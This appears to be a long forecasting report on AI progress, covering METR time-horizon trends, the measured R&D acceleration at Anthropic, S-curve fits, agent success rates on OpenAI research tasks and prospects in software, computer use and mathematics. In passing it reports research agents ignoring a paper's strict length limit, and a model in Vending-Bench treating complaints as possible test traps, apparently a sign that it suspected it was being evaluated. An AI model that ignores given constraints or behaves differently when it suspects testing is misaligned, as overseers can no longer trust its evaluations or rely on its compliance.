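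The ECI doesn't fully solve this. It draws on dozens of benchmarks from many organisations, so it is good separate evidence that progress has been steady. But the rule that converts its points into task lengths comes from METR's measurements, so neither can confirm the other's doubling time. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion between two of METR's suites would take about 31 models measured on both, if they were as spread out and as noisy as the seven he had. If METR retests only a few older models on its November tasks, forecasters will have to treat the new results as a separate series with at most a handful of points.

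## Reasons progress could speed up or slow down

The projections above assume that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it at the same rate, so they could be too high or too low. AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, which may shorten the doubling time. But some of the recent growth came from sources that a company can use up.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees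 and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement behind this estimate, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

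That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

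Outsiders can't test some of the models that matter most to the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, whose training finished between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's own estimates were rising. By thezvi's account, its September document on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and a later one on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

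Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. That judgement carries some weight because thezvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

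### How much of it is due to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, then without AI help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

But other inputs have grown too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026. Companies can spend that money on researchers, data and computers for experiments, which should speed up their progress even if their AI tools stay the same. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and the 80% is the least certain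 number in its assessment.

The employees' own estimates are much higher, but METR gives them little weight. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people put little effort into their answers, and that one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code in a tenth of the time still has to wait for experiments to run.

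Output is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled. To illustrate this kind of argument, suppose output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for machine-written code. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

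### Whether the speedup feeds itself

A faster pace today doesn't mean that the pace will keep rising. Suppose each year's worth of progress, at the old rate, multiplies research output by *a*, because better models help more. It also makes the next year's worth harder to achieve by a factor *b*, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. After *n* such steps, the pace has changed by

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

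If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.3, the pace rises by 77% after four steps, but if *a* is 1.2 instead, it falls by 27%. So the same kind of AI help can lead to runaway acceleration or fade, depending on *a* and *b*, which outsiders can't measure well.

METR expected no strong diminishing returns and no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. People METR surveyed for an earlier study of AI tools expected the gains to continue, but more slowly. They valued their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027 (METR, 2026). The multiple grew about 54% in the first year, and they expected it to grow 25% in the second.

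Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A company can double its pace with very good AI assistants, but research that continues without people would need models that can pick promising questions.

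Forecasts of an early takeoff depend on that gap closing soon. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. Thezvi puts the twofold speedup several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the AI Futures Project had judged progress in 2025 to be slower than in its scenario. Both can be right if AI began helping researchers sooner than expected but the resulting models came later. Naam notes that the project's leaders still forecast a singularity fairly soon, but he thinks the data from real work contradict that forecast.

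### An S-curve instead of an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data fit a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted their 50% time horizons to

$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)}}$$

This curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its halfway point (the inflection), and then levels off at γ. Their fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

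That result implies a ceiling, because the curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. o3 and GPT-5 came out on either side of the inflection, and doubling their horizons on the paper's task suite gives a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper. METR had changed its suite by then, but doubling GPT-5's horizon on the new suite still gives only about seven hours.

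The S-curve fitted the older data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, missing a 150-minute horizon by 30 minutes adds 900 to the total squared error, while predicting one minute for a model that manages six seconds adds less than 1, even though that prediction is ten times too high.

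Their second model is harder to dismiss. It splits ability into a base model *b* and reasoning *r*, each with its own S-curve:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(t)\bigr)$$

Because the base model and reasoning parts are multiplied together, growth in reasoning can make up for the base model leveling off, and the total keeps looking exponential until reasoning starts to level off too. The fit put the base model's inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

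The November reports of leading models completing tasks about a working week long are evidence against those dates. But growth could still depend on a series of inventions, each with its own limit. If so, a forecaster would need to estimate how much more reasoning training can improve models and whether another invention will arrive in time to sustain growth. Ge and colleagues consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

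### Reinforcement learning, chips and money

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after METR's January update, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small share of their training compute. If it uses 2% of that compute, a company can increase it 25-fold, to half the total, without buying more chips. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which has risen three- to fourfold a year. The post predicted that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to seven in 2026 or 2027.

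Readers of the post noticed that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. But in May, METR's best 80% figure was about double the previous best, and by November the reported doubling time still showed no clear sign of the slowdown. The post had also guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research around early 2028. If METR is right about Anthropic, that happened more than a year earlier.

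A fitted doubling time is slow to reflect a change in pace. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for a year and a half and then every seven months for half a year, the average doubling time over the two years would still be only 4.1 months. Forecasters looking for a slowdown should check the headline trend and also compare the latest models with those from six months earlier.

Cost could also limit growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. Another year of 62% monthly growth would bring the median to nearly $800,000 a day, so growth has to slow. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's compute. But that compute also runs experiments,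 so heavier use of agents leaves less for experiments unless the company buys more.

Chips and power are more likely to limit progress after 2027 than before. Data centres take a long time to build, so most of the compute for the next year is probably under construction or already running. *METR Time Horizons* puts the limit around 2030, after which further growth at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars. A shortage in the next 12 months would be more likely to raise prices and tighten usage limits first, which can hold back a product while the best model continues to improve.

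### Pauses

A company can also slow down on purpose. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow the pace of improvement. At the time, METR was inside Anthropic measuring that pace, which had doubled. Several rivals supported the call, but a forecast should give little weight to promises to slow down until companies change their training schedules.

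If a horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-month halt in progress would set it back by 0.56 doublings, leaving it about 32% shorter at a given later date than it would otherwise have been. This is an upper estimate for a two-month pause in training, because researchers can still test ideas and prepare data in that time. One company's pause also affects the best available model only if that company would otherwise have built it.

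Moving people from capabilities work to safety work has a weaker and slower effect. OpenAI says the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires and partly through people changing projects.

### What would show up first

The times in this table are rough judgements, based on how often companies release leading models and how noisy the measurements are.

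| Cause | First sign | When it would be fairly clear |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | The best public models gain well over 14 ECI points a year, with little change in training compute | 6 to 12 months |
| S-curve | Each new model adds a similar number of hours to the horizon, or fewer, instead of multiplying it | Two or three leading models |
| Reinforcement learning runs short of room | Gains shrink in mathematics and coding, where it helped most | 6 to 12 months |
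| Cost, chips or power | Scores rise only with more spending per task; prices rise or limits tighten | 3 to 6 months |
| Training pause | A gap with no better model, then growth at the old rate | As soon as a company announces it, or after an unusually long gap |

One of these signs currently counts against a slowdown, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at a lower cost per task.

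### Three scenarios for the next 12 months

A forecaster can turn these arguments into numbers by giving each scenario a growth rate and a probability. The example again starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The probabilities are illustrative, and a reader who finds the S-curve argument more convincing can change them.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Weight | Chance of passing 160 hours |
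|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 7 months | 131 hours | 0.35 | 36% |
| Trend continues | 3.6 months | 403 hours | 0.45 | 96% |
| Speedup | 2.4 months | 1,280 hours | 0.20 | Over 99% |

The speedup is 1.5 times the current pace rather than twice, because METR's factor of two is relative to Anthropic's own past and the recent trend already includes some of that acceleration. Doubling the trend would count that part twice.

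The last column allows for uncertainty about the starting point, with the same 80% range of 20 to 80 hours as before. To get one probability, multiply each scenario's chance by its weight and add the results:

$$0.35 \times 0.36 + 0.45 \times 0.96 + 0.20 \times 1.00 \approx 0.76$$

Combining the scenarios in the same way at every length gives a median of about 335 hours and an 80% range of 95 to 1,330 hours. The low end is the same as in the previous section's simpler calculation, but the high end is more than twice as high because that calculation didn't include a speedup.

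The weights matter most for extreme outcomes. Giving the slowdown a weight of 0.20 and the speedup 0.35 raises the chance of passing 160 hours from 76% to 85%, and the chance of passing 1,000 hours from 16% to 26%. With the original weights, the chance of reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, is 4%. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 in 12 months would require a doubling every 2.1 months, which is faster than the speedup scenario. Forecasts that AI will do a person's year of work by late 2027 therefore depend on a stronger feedback loop than METR has measured so far, or a much higher starting point.

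New measurements should change the weights, but slowly at first. Suppose METR measures growth on an unchanged task suite, with an 80% error range of one doubling either way, and the result exactly matches the current trend. After six months, that would raise the weight on "trend continues" from 45% to only about 59%, because the three scenarios' predictions would still be less than two doublings apart. The same result after a year would raise it to about 88%.

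## How far test results carry over to real work

On METR's curve, with the slope from the earlier example, a model with a 40-hour time horizon would succeed at a three-hour task about 90% of the time. But OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed only 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. A forecast of next year's benchmark scores therefore needs a discount before it can serve as a forecast of usefulness, and the right discount varies a lot with the kind of work.

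### What agents finish at OpenAI

The 46% comes from the research-acceleration study that OpenAI published on 18 November, and is up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success without human help rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. The odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, so the agents improved faster on the tasks they had been worse at.

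Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. In the September edition of the study, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, sorted the tasks by how long a human would probably have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are left out as uncertain, for example, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November edition, so the results from the two editions can't be treated as a single series.

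The September edition also reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. A success rate that includes such help can be more than twice the rate for unaided work. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because it sets no success rate and allows for direction, though someone who read only the announcement would probably have expected a higher rate.

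The rates differ widely by kind of work. Two of the figures below come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's summary.

| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
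| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 54 points, more than twice the improvement from March to October on two- to four-hour tasks. Broader categories show a smaller spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Task length may explain some of these differences, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing serving code. Serving code can be run and timed, so a lack of automatic checks can't be the whole reason for the 25%.

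OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. In an invented example, agents succeed on 40% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 25%. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 34% even if the agents haven't improved. People who trust the agents more may also start giving them harder work, which would lower the rate.

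### Nine minutes, or sixteen

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, thinks these data undermine the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents' success rate drops below 80% when tasks are longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

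OpenAI's two published rates allow a rough check. If the two groups of tasks stand for lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), a curve of METR's form through both rates gives:

| Month | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, because he had adjusted his upwards and this one is unadjusted. The 50% length doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% length barely moved. Rounding in the published percentages could shift either 80% figure by about four minutes, and the calculation extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Naam's claim that reliable success at work is still limited to short tasks is well supported, but his claim that progress is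 also much slower depends heavily on using the 80% threshold.

One possible explanation is that the agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing some tasks of every length for reasons unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous request, an impossible task or a broken tool. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases and says his conclusions hardly change. But if 10% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the curve for the remaining tasks would reach 80% at 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would reach 80% at 44 minutes, and no agent could score above 80% on the full set.

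The human times also contribute to the gap. METR's times are for a skilled person who doesn't know the project, and by an estimate that Naam cites, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, the 33-fold gap could shrink to 3.3-fold, or about seven months of progress at four months per doubling. If experts are only three times as fast, the gap is 11-fold, or about 14 months. Errors in the estimated times would also lower the 80% length, because a group labelled "15 minutes" would include agents' failures on tasks that really take two hours.

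Test tasks and real tasks are also chosen differently. METR (2026) says that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, while a researcher at OpenAI delegates whatever work needs doing at the time. Neither is a random sample of work. Results also differ widely between tests. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly track an engineer's hours, didn't correlate with a model's chance of success.

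The largest plausible allowances for impossible tasks and for faster experts would together nearly close Naam's gap at OpenAI, but both are unlikely to be that large at once. Even if they explained the whole gap, a researcher whose task failed because the request was vague would still have no finished work. The gap in what models can do is therefore smaller than the gap in what people get from them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, but people disagree about how to interpret this.

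### Work without an answer key

Most of those tasks at least had an outcome that someone could establish. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR also covers work where success is slow or hard to judge. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful in the evaluation-design tasks, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR nevertheless describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". That is consistent with the lack of useful designs only if the bar is set below what would make a design useful, or if a design can meet the written criteria and still be something nobody wants to run. A forecaster can infer from these grades that models are improving, but not how fast, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. The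 scores also depend on the taste of one organisation's staff. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A more demanding trial gave agents whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team led from Princeton found two AI papers that hadn't yet been published and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars of API credits and their own computing power to answer those questions. Because the results weren't online, the agents couldn't have looked them up or learned them in training. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

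The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent and hours left before the deadline, although the instructions encouraged them to use the money. They also ignored the paper's strict length limit.

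Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the question. The lead researchers are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. They acknowledge that this could influence their work, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. One reader pointed out that budgeting time, keeping notes and deciding when work is finished depend on the harness as much as on the model. A better harness might fairly soon stop agents from leaving so much of their budget unspent. Abandoning a good idea because of bad data looks harder to fix that way, though the team's members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck in their first plan.

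### More activity, and how much more output

Measures of activity are easier to collect than measures of finished work, and they tend to rise faster. At OpenAI, the time that agents spent running rose from 0.5 workdays per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October. The company reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown, and the number of experiments doesn't measure what they achieved. Fewer researchers were posting in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. These changes are better evidence of useful work, because answering those questions used to take up colleagues' time.

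OpenAI measures output by its models' progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's public trend. That difference is modest compared with an elevenfold rise in agent time. It may be overstated because OpenAI's models score higher on its own version of the index, but it may also understate the effect of agents because most of the period came before OpenAI's researchers used them so heavily.

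Even excellent agents may speed up a project less than expected. If they do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

An agent that does 60% of a project a hundred times as fast makes the project about 2.5 times as fast, because people still need the original time for the other 40%.

Low success rates can still be worth having, though. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The survey is tiny, and its respondents build the product, but the preference makes sense if failures are cheap. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability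 *p*, and asking for the work and checking it takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task as before. On average the agent saves

$$pT - c \text{ hours}$$

Delegating a six-hour task with a 35% chance of success saves time on average if asking and checking take less than 2.1 hours. A forecaster who used Naam's 80% threshold to decide what is worth delegating would wrongly rule out this task.

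Undetected errors can erase the time saved by delegating. Delegating a three-hour task that has a 46% chance of success and takes half an hour to check saves about 53 minutes on average. But if one attempt in 20 contains a mistake that gets past the check and later takes 20 hours to fix, those mistakes add an average of one hour per task, so delegating loses seven minutes.

### Applying the discount

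When a program can check the result of a task, a trend in coding or mathematics scores is a fair guide to the direction of progress, because developers can train on similar tasks and an agent can test its own work as it goes. For a task such as choosing a research topic, which a program can't check, METR's judgement tasks are a closer comparison, and a rapid rise in programming scores should move the forecast only a little.

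Missing context is harder to see, because the person who writes the request already has it. As Lee points out, workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, the goal can change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. If a good freelancer who had never met the client would need to ask several questions after receiving the same request and files, the benchmark score is a poor guide to how the model will do on the task as it stands. Writing down the answers or giving the agent access to the right files may close some of that gap without a better model.

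The harm an error does depends on how soon somebody finds it. A wrong formula in a draft budget may take ten minutes to fix, but the same formula in a signed contract may do far more damage. Forecasters should therefore say who reviews the work, and whether that person can spot a mistake in much less time than the job itself would take. OpenAI's researchers are well placed to spot mistakes quickly, yet they still report that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. If agents return ten tasks and each needs 20 minutes of review, an expert will spend more than three hours checking them. A better model won't shorten that time until the expert trusts the results enough to check less.

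The best starting point is a success rate on one's own work. For *Research Update* (2025), METR gave AI agents 18 real issues that had taken the maintainers of two open-source software projects between 20 minutes and four hours. It scored the agents' work both with the projects' automatic tests and by hand against a rubric. The gap between the two scores is how much to discount a success rate based on automatic tests alone. An office could do the same with 20 finished jobs whose outcomes it already knows. The standard error would be about 11 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, so the office could distinguish 40% from 80% but not 50% from 60%. It should also avoid drawing most of its jobs from one source, a weakness of METR's sample, in which 15 of the 18 issues came from one project.

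With a starting rate, a forecaster can carry the present gap between the test and the work forward in log-odds:

$$\text{work}_{\text{next year}} = \text{test}_{\text{next year}} - (\text{test}_{\text{now}} - \text{work}_{\text{now}})$$

For OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks, the current test figure is 90%, based on the 40-hour horizon, and the work figure is 46%. The median forecast from the three growth scenarios was a horizon of about 335 hours in a year, which implies 98% on a three-hour test task. If the gap between the test and work figures stays constant, the work figure would then be 84%. Extending the March-to-October rise in OpenAI's own figures for another year also gives 84%.

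That agreement is partly luck, because the 40-hour starting point was only an illustration. Both calculations are also probably too optimistic, because they assume that agents could eventually succeed at every task. If 15% of the requests are impossible as written, extending OpenAI's rise gives 76%. If success at work also improves at half its recent pace, measured in log-odds, the figure is about 65%. A median of around 75% for October 2027 seems reasonable, though the result could be well below that. This forecast applies to researchers at an AI company who write their own requests and know how to check the answers. An insurance office that gets 20% in its own trial today should use that figure as its starting point.

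## Capabilities that may come next

Forecasters looking at the 6 to 18 months after December 2026 can start by asking how much of each capability current models already have. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at least a little. For tasks it can't do, he would estimate the difficulty from other evidence, such as how much training data exists and how easy it is to reward success. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table includes neither programming nor mathematics, so nobody could have extrapolated those skills from it.

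Erdil is mainly concerned with forecasts several years ahead. Over 18 months, forecasters can extrapolate progress on most of the skills below, because the best models already score well above zero on them. The exceptions are learning from use and judgement when feedback is slow.

Progress also differs by skill. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 164 on a software version, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the software version. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores is about five months of progress. Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174 on the overall index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe that score in *The Epoch Brief* as above trend but only one data point.

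### Software projects lasting several days

Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 helped build a working operating system from scratch in eight days. The project used more than 1,000 agents, which would amount to about 22 years of agent time if they all ran throughout. It is therefore better evidence that agents can coordinate than that one agent can keep a project on course for a week. Fable 5.2 also helped move a live service from one programming language to another, after which the service started about 26 times faster.

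Gains on ordinary tests are smaller. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Mint reports that it scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, it scored 85.6%, below Opus 5.5's 91.2%.

The next step is a model that finishes week-long jobs reliably enough for a manager to plan around the result. That requires a long 80% time horizon, which can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 hours would need a 50% horizon of about 430 hours. If the ratio were 5, as in the earlier example with a β of 0.86, it would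 need 200 hours. The three growth scenarios give a 41% chance that the 50% horizon passes 430 hours within 12 months and a 68% chance that it passes 200 hours.

Such growth is plausible in software, where a program can check much of the work. But an early design mistake could still spoil a long project. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong database on Monday may pass every test until the program runs on real data on Friday. Vague requests are another obstacle. OpenAI's agents still finish only 35% of its researchers' four- to eight-hour tasks without help. METR's 80% horizon is the best single result to watch, though it would be more convincing if maintainers of well-known projects also accepted a few week-long changes made by agents.

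### Operating a computer and running errands

thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of desktop computer tasks, with partial credit and 55% when only completed tasks count. If both scores come from the same attempts, the model earned on average about three-quarters of the points on the 45% of tasks it failed, so many of those failures were probably close to success.

Finishing most of those jobs therefore looks within reach as the next step. A program can check whether a file was saved or a calendar entry exists, so developers can train models directly to produce those results. But earlier Claude models had already reached 87% and 53%, so recent progress has been slow. On the office tasks of AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 rose from 42.5% to 51.4%, but thezvi attributes the gain essentially to spending more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads that test with 53.9%.

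Errands add difficulties that most desktop tests leave out. Many websites block automated visitors, and a model that books the wrong flight may be unable to cancel it. Some errands also involve people whose interests conflict with the user's. In Vending-Bench, a test run by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 negotiated poorly and paid 40% more for its stock. The model also treated suppliers' failures and customers' complaints as possible traps set to test it. Some may have been, so it might have done better in a real shop, but a shopping assistant that treats ordinary complaints as traps would be a nuisance.

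Errands in the physical world are further off. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which simulates a two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specifically for robots. That is surprisingly good for a general model, but a simulation doesn't test whether the model can work in an unfamiliar real kitchen.

A score of 75% on OSWorld 2.1 under strict scoring, which gives no credit for partly completed tasks, would show real progress in ordinary computer use. Partial-credit scores are already too close to the maximum to be useful.

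### Research mathematics and scientific analysis

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of Astra. The Insider's *OpenAI отчиталась о десяти математических прорывах новой модели Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that none of the problems had seen substantial progress for at least ten years. One result concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. OpenAI says Astra constructed a group that finite models cannot reproduce even approximately, and whether such groups exist had been unknown for more than 25 years. Another result improved the known limits on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, for the first time since 1978.

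OpenAI also published versions of all ten proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check that each step follows from the last. The check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, or whether the formal statement means the same as the problem mathematicians had in mind, so a proof that passes may prove something slightly different. The accompanying manuscript was 249 pages long, and specialists were still assessing it when The Insider published its article.

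In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi writes that finding the ten solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and said it hadn't spent much on each. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus objects that OpenAI never said how many problems it tried, so readers can't calculate the success rate.

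The objection is fair, because ten successes in 20 attempts would be a very different achievement from ten in 1,000. But attempts are cheap enough to make even a poor success rate valuable. If each attempt cost about $200 and one in 100 succeeded, a solution would cost about $20,000 in tokens on average.

Marcus also notes that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using a public version of Claude Fable. Marcus concludes that Astra may be only an incremental advance. That may be right about Astra, but it also means that models people could already use had the ability to solve long-open problems, and nobody had asked the right questions. (Knowing that a problem has fallen to another model is itself a useful hint, even without seeing the proof.)

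Since then, besides the unvalidated Millennium proof and the improved bound on prime gaps, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence has published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computing. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that the start-up ran an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own system. Until specialists have checked the proof, a forecaster should treat the result as a claim rather than a solved problem.

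Models may also help check proofs. Anthropic says that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 30 hours, with very little human help. The theorem wasn't in doubt, but the same skill could shorten the time it takes to check new proofs.

The next step is for models to solve many problems from a list that someone else chose beforehand. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes one such list, made up of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. This supplies Marcus's denominator, the number of problems attempted, and prevents a company from announcing only its successes. Models could plausibly solve a good share of the list, since Astra's ten results settled three other Erdős problems. The rest may need ideas that more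 searching won't find.

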